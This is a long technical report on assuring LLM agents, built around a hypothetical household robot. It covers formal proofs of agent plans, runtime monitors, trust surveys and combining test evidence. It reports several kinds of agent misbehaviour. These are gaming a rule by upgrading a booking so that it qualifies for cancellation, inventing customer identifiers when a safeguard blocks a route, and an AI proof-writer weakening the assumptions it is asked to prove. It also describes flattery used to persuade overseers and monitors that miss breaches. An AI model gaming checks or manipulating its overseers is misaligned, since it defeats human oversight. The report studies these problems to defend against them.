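| τ²-Airline | 56% | 88% | $0.32 | $0.80 |
| τ²-Retail | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37 | $0.64 |
| Toolathlon (43 tasks with files and documents) | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97 | $0.43 |

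Success here means completing the task without breaking a rule. Soteria broke no rules with any model. It cost more in the two conversational benchmarks because it wrote a new plan at every turn. With Soteria, the weaker models cost less but succeeded less often, and on Toolathlon every model succeeded in less than a fifth of the tasks.

The proof contributed only modestly to these results. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini broke rules 13 times with an unverified plan and still broke them 10 times with a verified one, because the agent didn't always follow the plan. Gemini 3 Flash went from 27 violations to 24. Only the monitor brought violations to zero for both models. In a separate test with five runs and fewer planning attempts, Soteria's success rate with GPT-5.4-mini was 50.8%, barely above the 48.0% of a rival that uses only a monitor.

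The monitor enforces the same formulas that the researchers used to count violations, so finding zero violations confirms that the monitor works but not that the formulas capture the airline's policy. Writing the formulas took a few hours per benchmark, and the researchers corrected some wrong ones while checking the results.

One of their examples suggests that a formal rule can permit something the policy does not. An agent without safeguards upgraded a booking to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The benchmark gave the agent full marks, although the policy does not allow this. The formal rule on eligibility accepts any business-class booking, including one upgraded just to qualify. An agent that upgraded the booking, looked it up again and checked for departed flights would therefore seem to satisfy that rule too.

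Soteria also assumes that tools behave as described. It rejects plans that contain loops, so Jeeves's team would have to replace "Ring repairers until one answers" with a fixed number of attempts.

### Translating rules and losing tasks

Translating plain language into formal rules, the step that people had to correct in Soteria, is also the weak point in the wider literature. Dantas and colleagues report results from Planetarium, a benchmark for translating task descriptions into a formal planning language. GPT-4o produced valid syntax 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best model with special training reached 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models can do. The gap between the two measures still matters, because a computer can easily detect bad syntax, but a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning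 passes every automatic check and gives false assurance.

The survey also describes a "verifier tax". In one study on τ-bench, a safeguard blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the safeguard blocked one route, the agents tried others, such as inventing customer identifiers. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding as very low because it comes from one study of two small models.

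Soteria's results show a milder version of this. With Claude Opus 4.6 on the retail tasks, all three rival safeguards reduced the success rate from 46.5% to between 30% and 39%, while Soteria nearly doubled it. Another system in the survey, Agent-C, steers the LLM towards a permitted tool call instead of only refusing a forbidden one. It raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. The loss in task success therefore seems to come more from leaving the agent without a permitted next step than from enforcing rules. When Jeeves's payment check refuses a $240 invoice, the harness should give the agent the option of asking the owner about the extra $60.

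### Trying to prove ACE aligned

Shapiro and colleagues hope for "mathematical proofs of alignment". One property they could try to prove is a direct version of ACE's first principle, "the total amount of suffering never increases". To check it, the team would need a number for suffering in every state and a model of how each of Jeeves's actions affects everybody. The property is also wrong, because Jeeves would violate it by telling the owner that the dishwasher is beyond repair. A version about long-run suffering would allow bad news, but the model would then have to predict effects far into the future. If the team replaced suffering with something it could count, such as complaints, it might prove that a robot is aligned even though the robot hides bad news.

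ACE's claim about privileges is a better candidate for proof, since it concerns which layer can overrule which. The team can model each layer's LLM as free to pass on, change or drop any message. If the Aspirational Layer's veto has to pass through four other layers, a model checker will find a counterexample in which the Global Strategy Layer drops it and Jeeves pays. If the Aspirational Layer can stop the payment code directly, the veto can still arrive too late. The design guarantees that a veto prevents payment only if the payment code waits for explicit clearance from the Aspirational Layer.

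That proof would be useful, and ACE's designers could complete it before anyone built the robot. But it wouldn't show that the layer with authority uses it well. The Aspirational Layer's LLM might still approve a bad payment if a lower layer sent it a misleading summary.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of powerful AI systems supply a quantitative safety guarantee with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification within the world model. The guarantee may be a full proof or only an upper limit on the probability of harm.

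The main argument for proving key properties is that tests can find dangers but can't rule them out. For example, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The argument also draws an analogy with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

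Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model or specification. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, develop this objection for software in general, by separating three gaps through which a bad program can pass inspection:

| Gap | What differs | Example in Jeeves | What can narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement gap | What people want and what the requirements state | The property allows $240 on an approval of $180 | Owners' judgement |
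| Model gap | The real world and the model of it | The model assumes that only the owner can press the approval button, but a child uses the owner's phone | Observation of real use |
| Evaluation gap | What the program does within the model and what the evaluator checks | Tests never trigger the scheduled payment | More tests, or a proof |

A proof can close only the evaluation gap. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that the other two gaps have closed in an open, changing world. People can't state everything they want in advance, and may realise that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has paid its first four-figure one. A more detailed model of the world still leaves things out, and a proof within that model can't show what is missing. For example, the first proof in one study of a robot that hands objects to people missed a real failure.

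Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, show how a reasonable assumption can make a proof misleading. Each time their cruise-control agent looks, it receives four yes/no facts about the road and the driver, so the checker has to consider 16 combinations. Assuming that no driver brakes and accelerates at the same time removes four of them. But if the real software crashes when somebody presses both pedals, the car fails even though the proof succeeded. To catch this, the researchers turn the assumptions into a monitor that watches the real system and reports when one of them is false. Jeeves's harness could similarly raise an alarm if two approvals arrive from different phones within a minute.

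Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of the objection. They define the guarantee relative to the world model, admit that harm and causation are hard to formalise, and suggest using several models and erring towards caution. They also point out that tests rest on assumptions too, for example that the test cases resemble real use. That reply is partly convincing, because a proof at least requires people to write their assumptions down. But it doesn't explain how to get a trustworthy model of a whole society, which a guarantee about a very capable system would need.

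The objection is weaker for narrow properties. Krentsel and colleagues accept that both outer gaps can close for a circuit that adds two eight-bit numbers, if correct addition is all anyone wants from it. A check that compares an invoice with an approval record is more like that circuit than like a society.

### What an incompleteness result rules out

A stronger claim is that mathematics itself prevents complete safety verification. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, bases it on the complexity *K*(*x*) of a piece of data *x*, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million repetitions of "0" have low complexity, while a million random digits have high complexity. Hasan encodes an agent's input, its output and the policy together as *x*, and writes *P*(*x*) for "the output complies with the policy". The theorem states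 that any sound formal system has a limit beyond which it can't prove any statement of the form

$$P(x) \wedge K(x) > n$$

Suppose the system could prove, for arbitrarily large *n*, that some specific *x* needs more than *n* bits to describe. Then a simple program could search through all the system's proofs, find one for a given *n*, and print its *x*. The program needs only a fixed amount of code plus the digits of *n*, perhaps 1,020 bits for an *n* of one million. But the program is itself a description of *x*, which contradicts the proof that *x* needs more than a million bits.

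Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above a certain complexity, but the theorem shows only that the system can't prove that *x* is complex. Checking a payment doesn't require that proof. Suppose Jeeves receives an invoice for $180 with a million random digits in its reference field. The whole record is highly complex, but proving that the amount is within an approval of $180 takes one comparison. Whenever a program can decide whether a case complies with the policy, an ordinary formal system can prove that any compliant case complies, however complex it is, by following the program's steps.

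Since Turing's work in the 1930s, mathematicians have known that no program can correctly answer questions such as "will this code ever pay an unapproved bill?" for all possible code. Engineers deal with this by writing code so that a proof is possible and rejecting code they can't verify. Hasan similarly recommends attaching a proof to each case instead of looking for one verifier that covers everything. Soteria does roughly this when it checks each plan separately.

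### Cheap proofs and the right property

Finding a proof used to be the laborious part of formal verification, but AI has quickly changed this. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks.

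Proofs about everyday agents are far easier. In Soteria's airline tests, planning one turn of a conversation cost 0.3 to 1.9 cents on average, depending on the LLM, and usually took less than three seconds. GPT-5.4-mini produced a verified plan in 65 of 68 turns when it used Soteria's library of standard procedures. The team doesn't have to trust the AI that writes a proof, because the checker rejects faulty proofs.

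However, the checker can't establish whether the proven statement expresses the intended property. This was hardly a problem for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is short and mathematicians, who had studied it for 167 years, had long agreed on its meaning. "Jeeves pays only what the owner agreed to" has not been studied nearly as long, and its meaning depends on what owners mean by "agreed". The earlier versions of the payment property show how easily a precise formula can miss that meaning.

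A model checker can help with this too, by finding payments that satisfy the property but look odd, such as a payment months after the approval, two payments to one repairer, or a payment after the owner has rejected a later quote. People often find it easier to judge a concrete case than to state a general rule, so the team can ask owners which of these payments they would object to, then add a clause for each objection.

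The AI that writes the proofs should not be able to change what they prove. If its task is to make the checker accept the payment routine, the easiest solution may be to add the assumption that repairers never raise their prices. The routine would then pass the check for the stricter property unchanged. The team should therefore keep the properties and assumptions in a separate file that only people can edit, and have someone who understands the owner's wishes approve every change.

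## Measuring whether users trust the agent for good reasons

A proof can guarantee that Jeeves pays only what an owner has approved, but it doesn't protect owners who approve every quote without reading it. Shapiro and colleagues propose surveys in which users rate an ACE agent's effectiveness, transparency, trustworthiness and alignment. But users can rate an agent highly for bad reasons. An owner may give Jeeves top marks because it is polite, or because she never found out about its mistakes.

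### Trust, reliance and reliability

Researchers can easily confuse three quantities in a survey. Reported trust is the attitude an owner expresses towards Jeeves, reliance is what the owner does with Jeeves's proposals, and reliability is how often those proposals are right.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard account of how trust relates to reliance. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Trust guides reliance when a machine is too complex to understand completely, and problems arise when people rely on the machine more or less than they should. But trust is only one influence on reliance. An owner who distrusts Jeeves may still accept the first repairer it finds if the kitchen is flooding.

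*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants' reported reliance on an AI system correlated only weakly (0.26) with how often they used its explanations in their decisions. People who used the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance. One of them explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The owners who supervise Jeeves best may therefore be the ones who give it low trust scores.

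The most widely used trust questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, has 12 statements that people rate from 1 to 7. Some express confidence in the system and others suspicion. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (2019) that it skews answers towards positive ratings. *Trust in Automation* (2025), the HRI Scale Database's review, points out that the questionnaire's developers tested single words but published full statements. They did not report how they turned the words into statements, and it is unclear whether they ever tested the statements.

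An average of 5 out of 7 is therefore poor evidence that owners trust Jeeves. The scale is safer for comparing two versions of Jeeves, provided the bias affects both equally. The team can keep the survey questions if it pairs each one with something it can observe:

| Quality in the survey | What a high rating may reflect instead | What to measure alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | A pleasant experience | Whether the appliance works, and the owner's time and money |
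| Transparency | A feeling of understanding | Whether owners can predict what Jeeves will do |
| Trustworthiness | A general tendency to trust machines | Whether owners accept right proposals and reject wrong ones |
| Alignment | Jeeves's skill at justifying itself | Judgements of its actions by people who have not heard its justification |

### The arithmetic of appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting the agent's work when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 85% of Jeeves's proposals are right, and that owners accept 95% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. As shares of all proposals, the results are:

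| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80.75% | 4.25% | 85% |
| Wrong | 10.5% | 4.5% | 15% |
| Total | 91.25% | 8.75% | 100% |

The most important figure is the 10.5% of proposals that are wrong but that owners accept anyway (0.15 × 0.70). The overall acceptance rate of 91.25% does not show this. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes a similar overall measure, a "reliance rate", which is how often users agree with a system. Such a rate rises when users accept more advice, whether it is good or bad.

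These owners make the right decision 85.25% of the time (80.75% plus 4.5%). An owner who accepted everything without checking would be right 85% of the time, so checking adds only a quarter of a percentage point. Checking may still be worthwhile, because paying a fraudster is worse than delaying a good repair by a day. But the owners catch only 30% of the errors, far short of the 80% in the earlier claim about trustworthiness.

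Suppose the team hopes to reduce the acceptance of wrong proposals from 70% to 55% by showing the original quote beside each invoice. The number of people it needs in each group is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where *p*₁ is 0.70, *p*₂ is 0.55 and *p̄* is their average, 0.625. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The answer is 163 people per group, each judging one wrong proposal. If the improvement is real, accepted errors fall from 10.5% to 8.25% of all proposals.

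The team can recruit fewer people if each one judges several wrong proposals. If each person judges four, and we assume for illustration a correlation of 0.3 between one person's answers, the correction for repeated runs gives 78 people per group. But if only 15% of proposals are wrong, each person has to judge about 27 proposals to see four wrong ones.

Testing the original claim requires a separate calculation because the claim sets a minimum instead of comparing two groups. If 100 owners each face one planted error, at least 87 have to catch it to support a catch rate of at least 80% with 95% confidence. The team also has to report how many correct proposals owners accept, since a warning that made owners suspicious of everything would improve the catch rate too.

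### Designing the study

The participants should resemble the people who will live with Jeeves, including some who know nothing about appliances and some who dislike gadgets. The team should then randomly assign whole households to the versions it wants to compare, because family members given different versions would talk and soon discover that one of them has the version with explanations.

As with the earlier claim about trustworthiness, some of Jeeves's proposals have to be deliberately wrong, and the harness blocks them before any money moves. The best errors to plant are ones Jeeves has made in earlier tests, such as proposing to pay an inflated invoice or hire a repairer who doesn't service that brand. Planting too many would probably make owners suspicious, so they would look more careful than they are at home.

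During each task, the study records what owners open, how long they look and whether they accept. Questions about confidence come after the decision, and the trust questionnaire comes last. If asked earlier, a question like "How carefully did you check this invoice?" would remind owners to check the next one.

One session is too short, because owners may relax as Jeeves succeeds or become more careful after it fails. The earlier claim was about owners with at least a month's experience. What they learn in that month depends on whether they find out about its mistakes, as Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, show. Their participants discussed five reasoning questions with an LLM. In the first four conversations, the LLM argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never. The table shows how often it then won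 over participants who disagreed with it on the fifth question:

| The assistant's record | Participants learned the correct answers (123 people) | Participants got no feedback (128 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

When participants got no feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no difference to the assistant's influence. Yet these participants rated the always-right assistant as being wrong less often than the other two (3.0 against 4.0 on a 7-point scale). A survey would therefore have suggested that people noticed the difference, even though it did not affect what they did. The participants were psychology students with little confidence on the fifth question, so owners who know something about dishwashers may be harder to influence.

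An owner learns within a day or so whether the dishwasher still leaks, but may never learn that the repairer charged $60 too much. Owners could therefore learn to judge Jeeves's repairs well but not its prices. The team should give some households feedback on prices and others none, since only the second group resembles ordinary life.

As with the other claims, the team should register the measures, sample size and rules for excluding participants before the study starts. It should also name one main outcome, here how often users accept wrong proposals, because a survey with dozens of questions will nearly always produce some favourable result.

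An ethics committee has to approve the study before recruitment, particularly because planting errors deceives participants. Jones and colleagues said in the consent form that some deception was necessary. Afterwards they explained what the assistant had done and gave everyone the correct answers. For Jeeves, the team also needs consent from other people in the household and from any real repairers, whose conversations it would record.

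### What an explanation can change

Suppose Jeeves starts adding a reason to each proposal, such as "I compared three quotes, and this repairer has good reviews". Reported trust rises from 4.6 to 5.4 out of 7, and owners accept 98% of right proposals, but they still accept 70% of wrong ones (again illustrative). Accepted errors remain at 10.5% of all proposals, while the share of correct decisions rises from 85.25% to 87.8% because owners turn down fewer right proposals. The team could truthfully report that explanations increased both trust and accuracy, although owners are no better at spotting mistakes.

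*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. In a preregistered experiment, 240 people judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI designed to be right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised the acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, which is not a detectable difference. Overall accuracy improved slightly, as in the Jeeves example.

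The experiment also tested a display that showed separately what the AI concluded from the photographs and from the written specifications. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, disagreement between the two conclusions did not alert people to errors, but agreement made them more likely to follow the AI's advice. When the conclusions agreed, people with the display accepted right advice 80.0% of the time, compared with 70.8% without it, and overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5%. Agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had kept the AI's accuracy at 75% whether or not the conclusions agreed.

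Both assessments came from the same model, which is also likely in Jeeves. If a screen shows that the Global Strategy Layer and the Aspirational Layer have both approved a repairer, users may think they are seeing two independent opinions when one LLM produced both. The team should test such a display before including it.

Participants made the right decision in 62–67% of cases, depending on the display, while accepting every piece of advice would have given 75%. They overrode right advice more than twice as often as wrong advice. When an agent is usually right and its users have no good way to check it, encouraging them to override it more often can make the results worse. Users need information about the case itself, such as the original quote, more than an account of how the agent reasoned.

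Explanations can also raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

### Experiments with LLM agents

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes the experiment closest to Jeeves's work. The 248 participants used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, including paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. The researchers assigned participants to four groups, which differed in whether people could edit the plan and whether they could correct each action.

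He and colleagues expected that taking part would help people judge when to trust the assistant, but found no such benefit. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, only 10% and 3% of participants distrusted the flawed plan for the television repair. They suggest that the plans misled people by being clearly structured and looking plausible.

Involving users improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others. The assistant booked the repair correctly in 44% of cases when it worked alone and in 52% when people could change both the plan and the actions. But people also spoiled good plans, and the success rate for setting an alarm fell from 95% without human involvement to 75% when people could edit only the plan. Involvement also increased users' mental effort. Jeeves's team should therefore ask owners to decide the things they know best, such as the price limit, and be cautious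 about inviting them to rewrite the whole plan.

The trust scores in this study seem to reflect the participants as much as the assistant. People's general propensity to trust correlated at 0.70 with their reported trust in the assistant, but hardly at all with how well the tasks went. More than 80% of the written comments leaned positive, although the success rate was only 52%. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old and weak model. A current model would make fewer mistakes, but those might be even harder to spot among well-written plans.

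Two 2026 studies show how much people's confidence can differ from their success when they supervise newer agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning the code passed the automatic checks but didn't meet all the requirements. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions.

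Participants failed to resolve 43 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator than confidence of whether they had resolved the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on the others. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

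In a short follow-up, the study's participants did three tasks, saw how their solutions had performed, and then did three more. They resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, while their average confidence hardly changed (4.17 and 4.09). Practice may explain part of the gain, but showing Jeeves's owners which errors they missed might also improve their checking.

Any extra vigilance may fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. If the pattern holds, an owner who has just caught Jeeves in a mistake will check the next invoice carefully but may approve the one after that with little scrutiny.

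Better displays do not necessarily solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that a web-browsing agent shows its users. The new version listed the task's requirements, marked whether the agent had met each one, and linked each mark to the relevant screenshot. Twelve people used both versions to judge finished tasks, half of which the agent had answered incorrectly.

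Participants correctly judged 35 of 48 answers with the old display and 37 of 48 with the new one. The new display also helped them find errors faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they approved a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old. The researchers suspect that the green check marks raised confidence in wrong answers, because they appeared even where the agent had wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement. Twelve participants are too few to be sure, but a row of green check marks under each of Jeeves's proposals could plausibly have the same effect.

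A satisfaction survey might not show whether users trust the agent for good reasons. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that interactions people find helpful can still weaken the independence and scepticism they need to supervise an agent. If owners rate a new version of Jeeves higher because it is smoother to use, the team should check whether they also catch fewer errors before counting the higher rating as an improvement.

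### What users can judge about ethics

Owners can judge many concrete actions, but only those they see. They know whether they meant to approve $240, and whether they mind Jeeves telling a repairer that the house will be empty on Thursday. But if Jeeves gets a discount by lying to the repairer about a rival quote, the owner sees only a low price and may rate Jeeves as perfectly aligned.

Users find it even harder to judge an agent's intentions than its reliability. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, participants who received feedback realised that the always-wrong assistant was unreliable. But they rated honest errors (5.7 out of 7) almost as likely as the true explanation, that somebody had instructed the assistant to mislead them (5.9). An owner's impression that Jeeves means well is therefore weak evidence about its honesty, and the team should compare what Jeeves told people with the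 trace.

Whose values should count is partly up to whoever writes Jeeves's principles. In ACE, the mission puts the family's interests first, but the principles above it concern everyone's suffering and prosperity, so a survey of owners covers only the mission. The repairer has an interest in honest treatment and prompt payment, and other household members' interests differ from the owner's. All of them should be able to judge the actions that affect them.

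An average can then hide disagreement between groups. Suppose 80 owners and 20 teenagers judge whether Jeeves may read family messages to find a convenient time for a repair. If 90% of the owners and 10% of the teenagers approve, the overall approval rate is 74%, even though 18 of the 20 teenagers, who have the most to lose, disapprove. The team should report each group separately, along with how many people strongly object and why, so that whoever decides whether Jeeves may read the messages knows whom they would be overruling.

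### When the agent argues its own case

An owner's approval is evidence that a proposal is right only if owners approve right proposals more often than wrong ones. In the earlier example, 85% of all proposals were right, compared with 88.5% of accepted ones (80.75 out of 91.25), so approval raised the probability that a proposal was right by only 3.5 percentage points. If Jeeves could persuade owners to accept wrong proposals as often as right ones, approval would not raise that probability at all.

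Current systems are very persuasive. Jones and colleagues cite two 2026 studies by Hackenburg and colleagues in which LLMs influenced people's political opinions as effectively as expert political consultants and debaters. In Jones and colleagues' own experiments, flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success. A household robot that has learned what pleases its owner would be well placed to flatter them.

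The more confident the students were in their own answer, the less often the assistant won them over. In the first conversation of both student experiments, before the assistant had a track record, it won over 84% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. Arguing for the truth no longer gave it an advantage by the final question, on which participants were much less sure of their own answers. Owners may therefore resist a false argument about something they know, but be easily misled about a trade they know nothing about.

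The team can measure Jeeves's influence by recording owners' decisions on a proposal before and after Jeeves argues for it. Owners first decide from a neutral description written by a person. Half of them consider a sound proposal, and the other half consider one with a planted error. If Jeeves's argument raises approval equally in both groups, the second decision reflects persuasion more than merit. Judgements about alignment should therefore come from the first decision, or from people who never hear Jeeves's argument.

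### What only users can establish

The team still needs users' opinions as well as bank records and proofs, because no record shows whether Jeeves has served somebody well. A repair may be cheap, prompt and properly approved, and still be bad service because the repairer arrived at seven in the morning and woke the baby. Only the family can report this, and its complaint may reveal a requirement that nobody had written down. Open questions such as "What did Jeeves do this month that you would rather it hadn't?" are better than a trust score for finding such problems.

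Finding out whether users understand the agent also requires testing them. The team can describe a new situation to owners, such as an invoice $60 above the quote, and ask what Jeeves will do, rather than ask whether Jeeves is transparent. The team then runs the case. An owner who expects Jeeves to ask for permission, when it actually refuses and cancels the repair, has misunderstood it, even if she finds it transparent.

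The team should also test whether people can stop the agent in practice. The earlier claim that Jeeves obeys every order to stop doesn't help an owner who can't find the button or who thinks "hang on a minute" counts as an order. While Jeeves is arranging a simulated repair, the team asks a participant to stop it, then records how long this takes and whether any message or payment still goes out. Some participants should be people who didn't set Jeeves up, such as a visiting grandparent or a babysitter, since they may be alone with it when something goes wrong.

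## Combining the results and deciding on release

Jeeves's team has results from component tests, simulated repairs, benchmarks, attacks, model checking and studies with families, and these may conflict. Somebody has to use them to decide whether the robot is ready for people's homes. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) give the most complete worked example of combining such results. They used a formal model, a simulator and trials with people to measure how often a robot succeeds in handing somebody an object.

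### A robot that hands people objects

The robot, BERT 2, helps a person assemble a table. It picks up an object, holds it out and waits. It should let go only if its sensors show that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling. Webster and colleagues set a target of success in at least 95% of attempts for factory use and at least 60% for a research prototype.

They began with PRISM, a model checker that calculates how likely a property is to hold. They had no measurements yet, so they assumed each sensor reading had a 95% chance of being right. The model gave a success rate of almost exactly 100%, because the robot could keep taking readings for up to 100 seconds until all three were right.

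In the simulator, which ran the robot's real control code, the robot succeeded in 80 of 100 attempts. It sometimes dropped the object, a possibility the model left out. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers had the real robot pick up and carry an object 100 times. It dropped the object only three times, so the simulator had overestimated how often this would happen.

Ten volunteers then attempted ten handovers each, after instructions and practice, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The pressure sensor missed a gentle pull in seven of the failures, the motion tracking lost the object in three, and the robot dropped the object in two.

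The researchers used these results to correct the simulator and the model. They made the simulator's physical properties more realistic, added occasional tracking errors, and weakened the simulated person's pull by trial and error until the failure rate roughly matched that in the trials. In 500 new simulations, the success rate was 87.8%. One simulation ended when the control software crashed, which had not happened in the trials.

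Putting the measured sensor failures into the formal model made almost no difference at first. The trials had measured failures per handover, but the model applied these rates to each reading and let the robot try again. When the researchers allowed only one reading per handover, the success rate fell to 90.0%. Adding drops reduced it to 88.2%, and adding the software crash reduced it to 88.0%. The final figure is simply the product of the success rates for the pressure sensor, the location sensor, the grip and the software:

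$$0.929 \times 0.969 \times 0.98 \times 0.998 \approx 0.880$$

Webster and colleagues conclude that the robot meets the 60% target but fails the 95% target. The first conclusion is safe, but the second is less certain than it looks because two of the ten volunteers accounted for seven of the 12 failures. If each volunteer counts as one observation, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 78% to 98%, so the trials don't show that the robot meets the 95% target, but they don't quite rule it out.

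### What the agreement is worth

The three methods gave results within 0.2 percentage points of each other, and Webster and colleagues report the average as 87.9% ± 0.1%. That margin measures only how closely the three figures agree. They had tuned the simulator to the trials, and taken three of the model's four rates from the trials and the fourth from the simulator. If the volunteers had succeeded only 70% of the time, the same procedure would have brought the other two figures down to about 70%. The average is therefore still as uncertain as the result of 100 trials with ten people.

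The earlier disagreements were more informative than the later agreement because they exposed the drops and the mistake about repeated readings. The agreement would have counted as independent evidence only if the researchers had stopped changing the simulator and the model, predicted the success rate for new volunteers, and then run the trials. Jeeves's team could do this by tuning its simulated owners to half the families in a home trial and predicting the results for the other half.

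Combining methods also helped because each could test requirements that another could not:

| Requirement | Formal model | 500 simulations | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reach a decision or time out | Holds with 99.8% probability | 499 of 500 passed | 93 of 93 passed |
| Don't hand over the object if the person isn't ready | Holds with 100% probability | 53 of 53 passed | Never arose |
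| Start at restricted speed | Not modelled | 437 of 500 passed | 78 of 98 passed |
| Move the hand slowly when close to the person | Not modelled | Never arose | 90 of 90 passed |

The trials never tested the rule about an unready person, because every volunteer was trying to succeed. Neither the simulations nor the proof completely fills this gap. The simulator's automatic check counted a person as unready whenever the sensors indicated it. The 53 cases match the number of times the sensors missed a pull (32) or a hand (21), so the simulated person was apparently ready every time. In the formal model, the person was always ready and the sensors never mistook an unready person for a ready one. None of the three methods tested the dangerous case, in which the sensors wrongly indicate that a distracted person has hold of the object.

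### A combined study of an LLM agent

BERT 2 ran on ordinary control code, without an LLM. No published study appears to combine a proof, simulations and trials with people to test one claim about an LLM agent. The closest is *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026), which applied several checks to the same 456 recorded runs of τ²-bench. In these runs, an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, helped a phone company's customers.

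| Check, in the order added | What it looks for | Runs flagged so far |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own score | Whether the required outcome occurred | 231 |
| Rule checker | Breaches of 19 company rules | 391 |
| Support checker | Certain actions that what the agent had read did not justify | 401 |
| Early-warning monitor | Patterns learned from failed runs | 407 |

In one run, the agent read that the contract for a phone line had ended but restored the line anyway. It still received full marks because the benchmark only required it to transfer the customer to a person, which it did. The agent broke the rule against restoring such lines in 30 runs, and the benchmark passed 22 of them. In another run, the agent read twice that a customer had plenty of data left, then sold the customer more. This broke none of the listed rules, but the support checker caught it.

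The early-warning monitor caught 161 of the 231 runs that the benchmark had marked as failures, but none of the 30 in which the agent wrongly restored a line. It missed these breaches because it had learned from the benchmark's scores, and the benchmark had missed them too. When Huang trained it on the breaches themselves, it caught 22 of the 30. The original monitor's agreement with the benchmark therefore does not independently confirm the benchmark's results.

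A flag does not confirm a fault, because Huang used simplified versions of published methods and allowed the monitor to raise false alarms in up to 10% of runs. The six runs that only the monitor flagged may therefore be harmless, and the 49 runs without a flag may contain faults that none of the checks looked for. Huang therefore sorts requirements into those the evidence establishes, those a method addresses but does not establish, and those no method addresses. Jeeves's team should keep a similar list, because people can easily mistake an untested claim for one that has passed.

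### When results conflict

Suppose the model checker finds no route to an unapproved payment and 3,000 simulated repairs contain none, but owners in a home trial dispute three of 200 payments (illustrative figures). The team should look for the cause in this order:

1. The claim. Check whether the methods tested the same statement. The model checker looks for an approval record, while the owners report what they agreed to. An owner who approved a repair but not the call-out fee is disputing the meaning of "approval".
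2. The operating conditions. Check whether the users, tasks and surroundings were the same. Perhaps every simulated household had one phone, while the family in the dispute had four.
3. The grader. Check whether it counted failures correctly. Webster and colleagues' first check for a successful handover began only after the sensors had given the go-ahead, so it would have missed an object that the robot dropped earlier. They rewrote it.
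4. The model. Check whether the formal model or the simulator left something out, such as the drops in the robot study.
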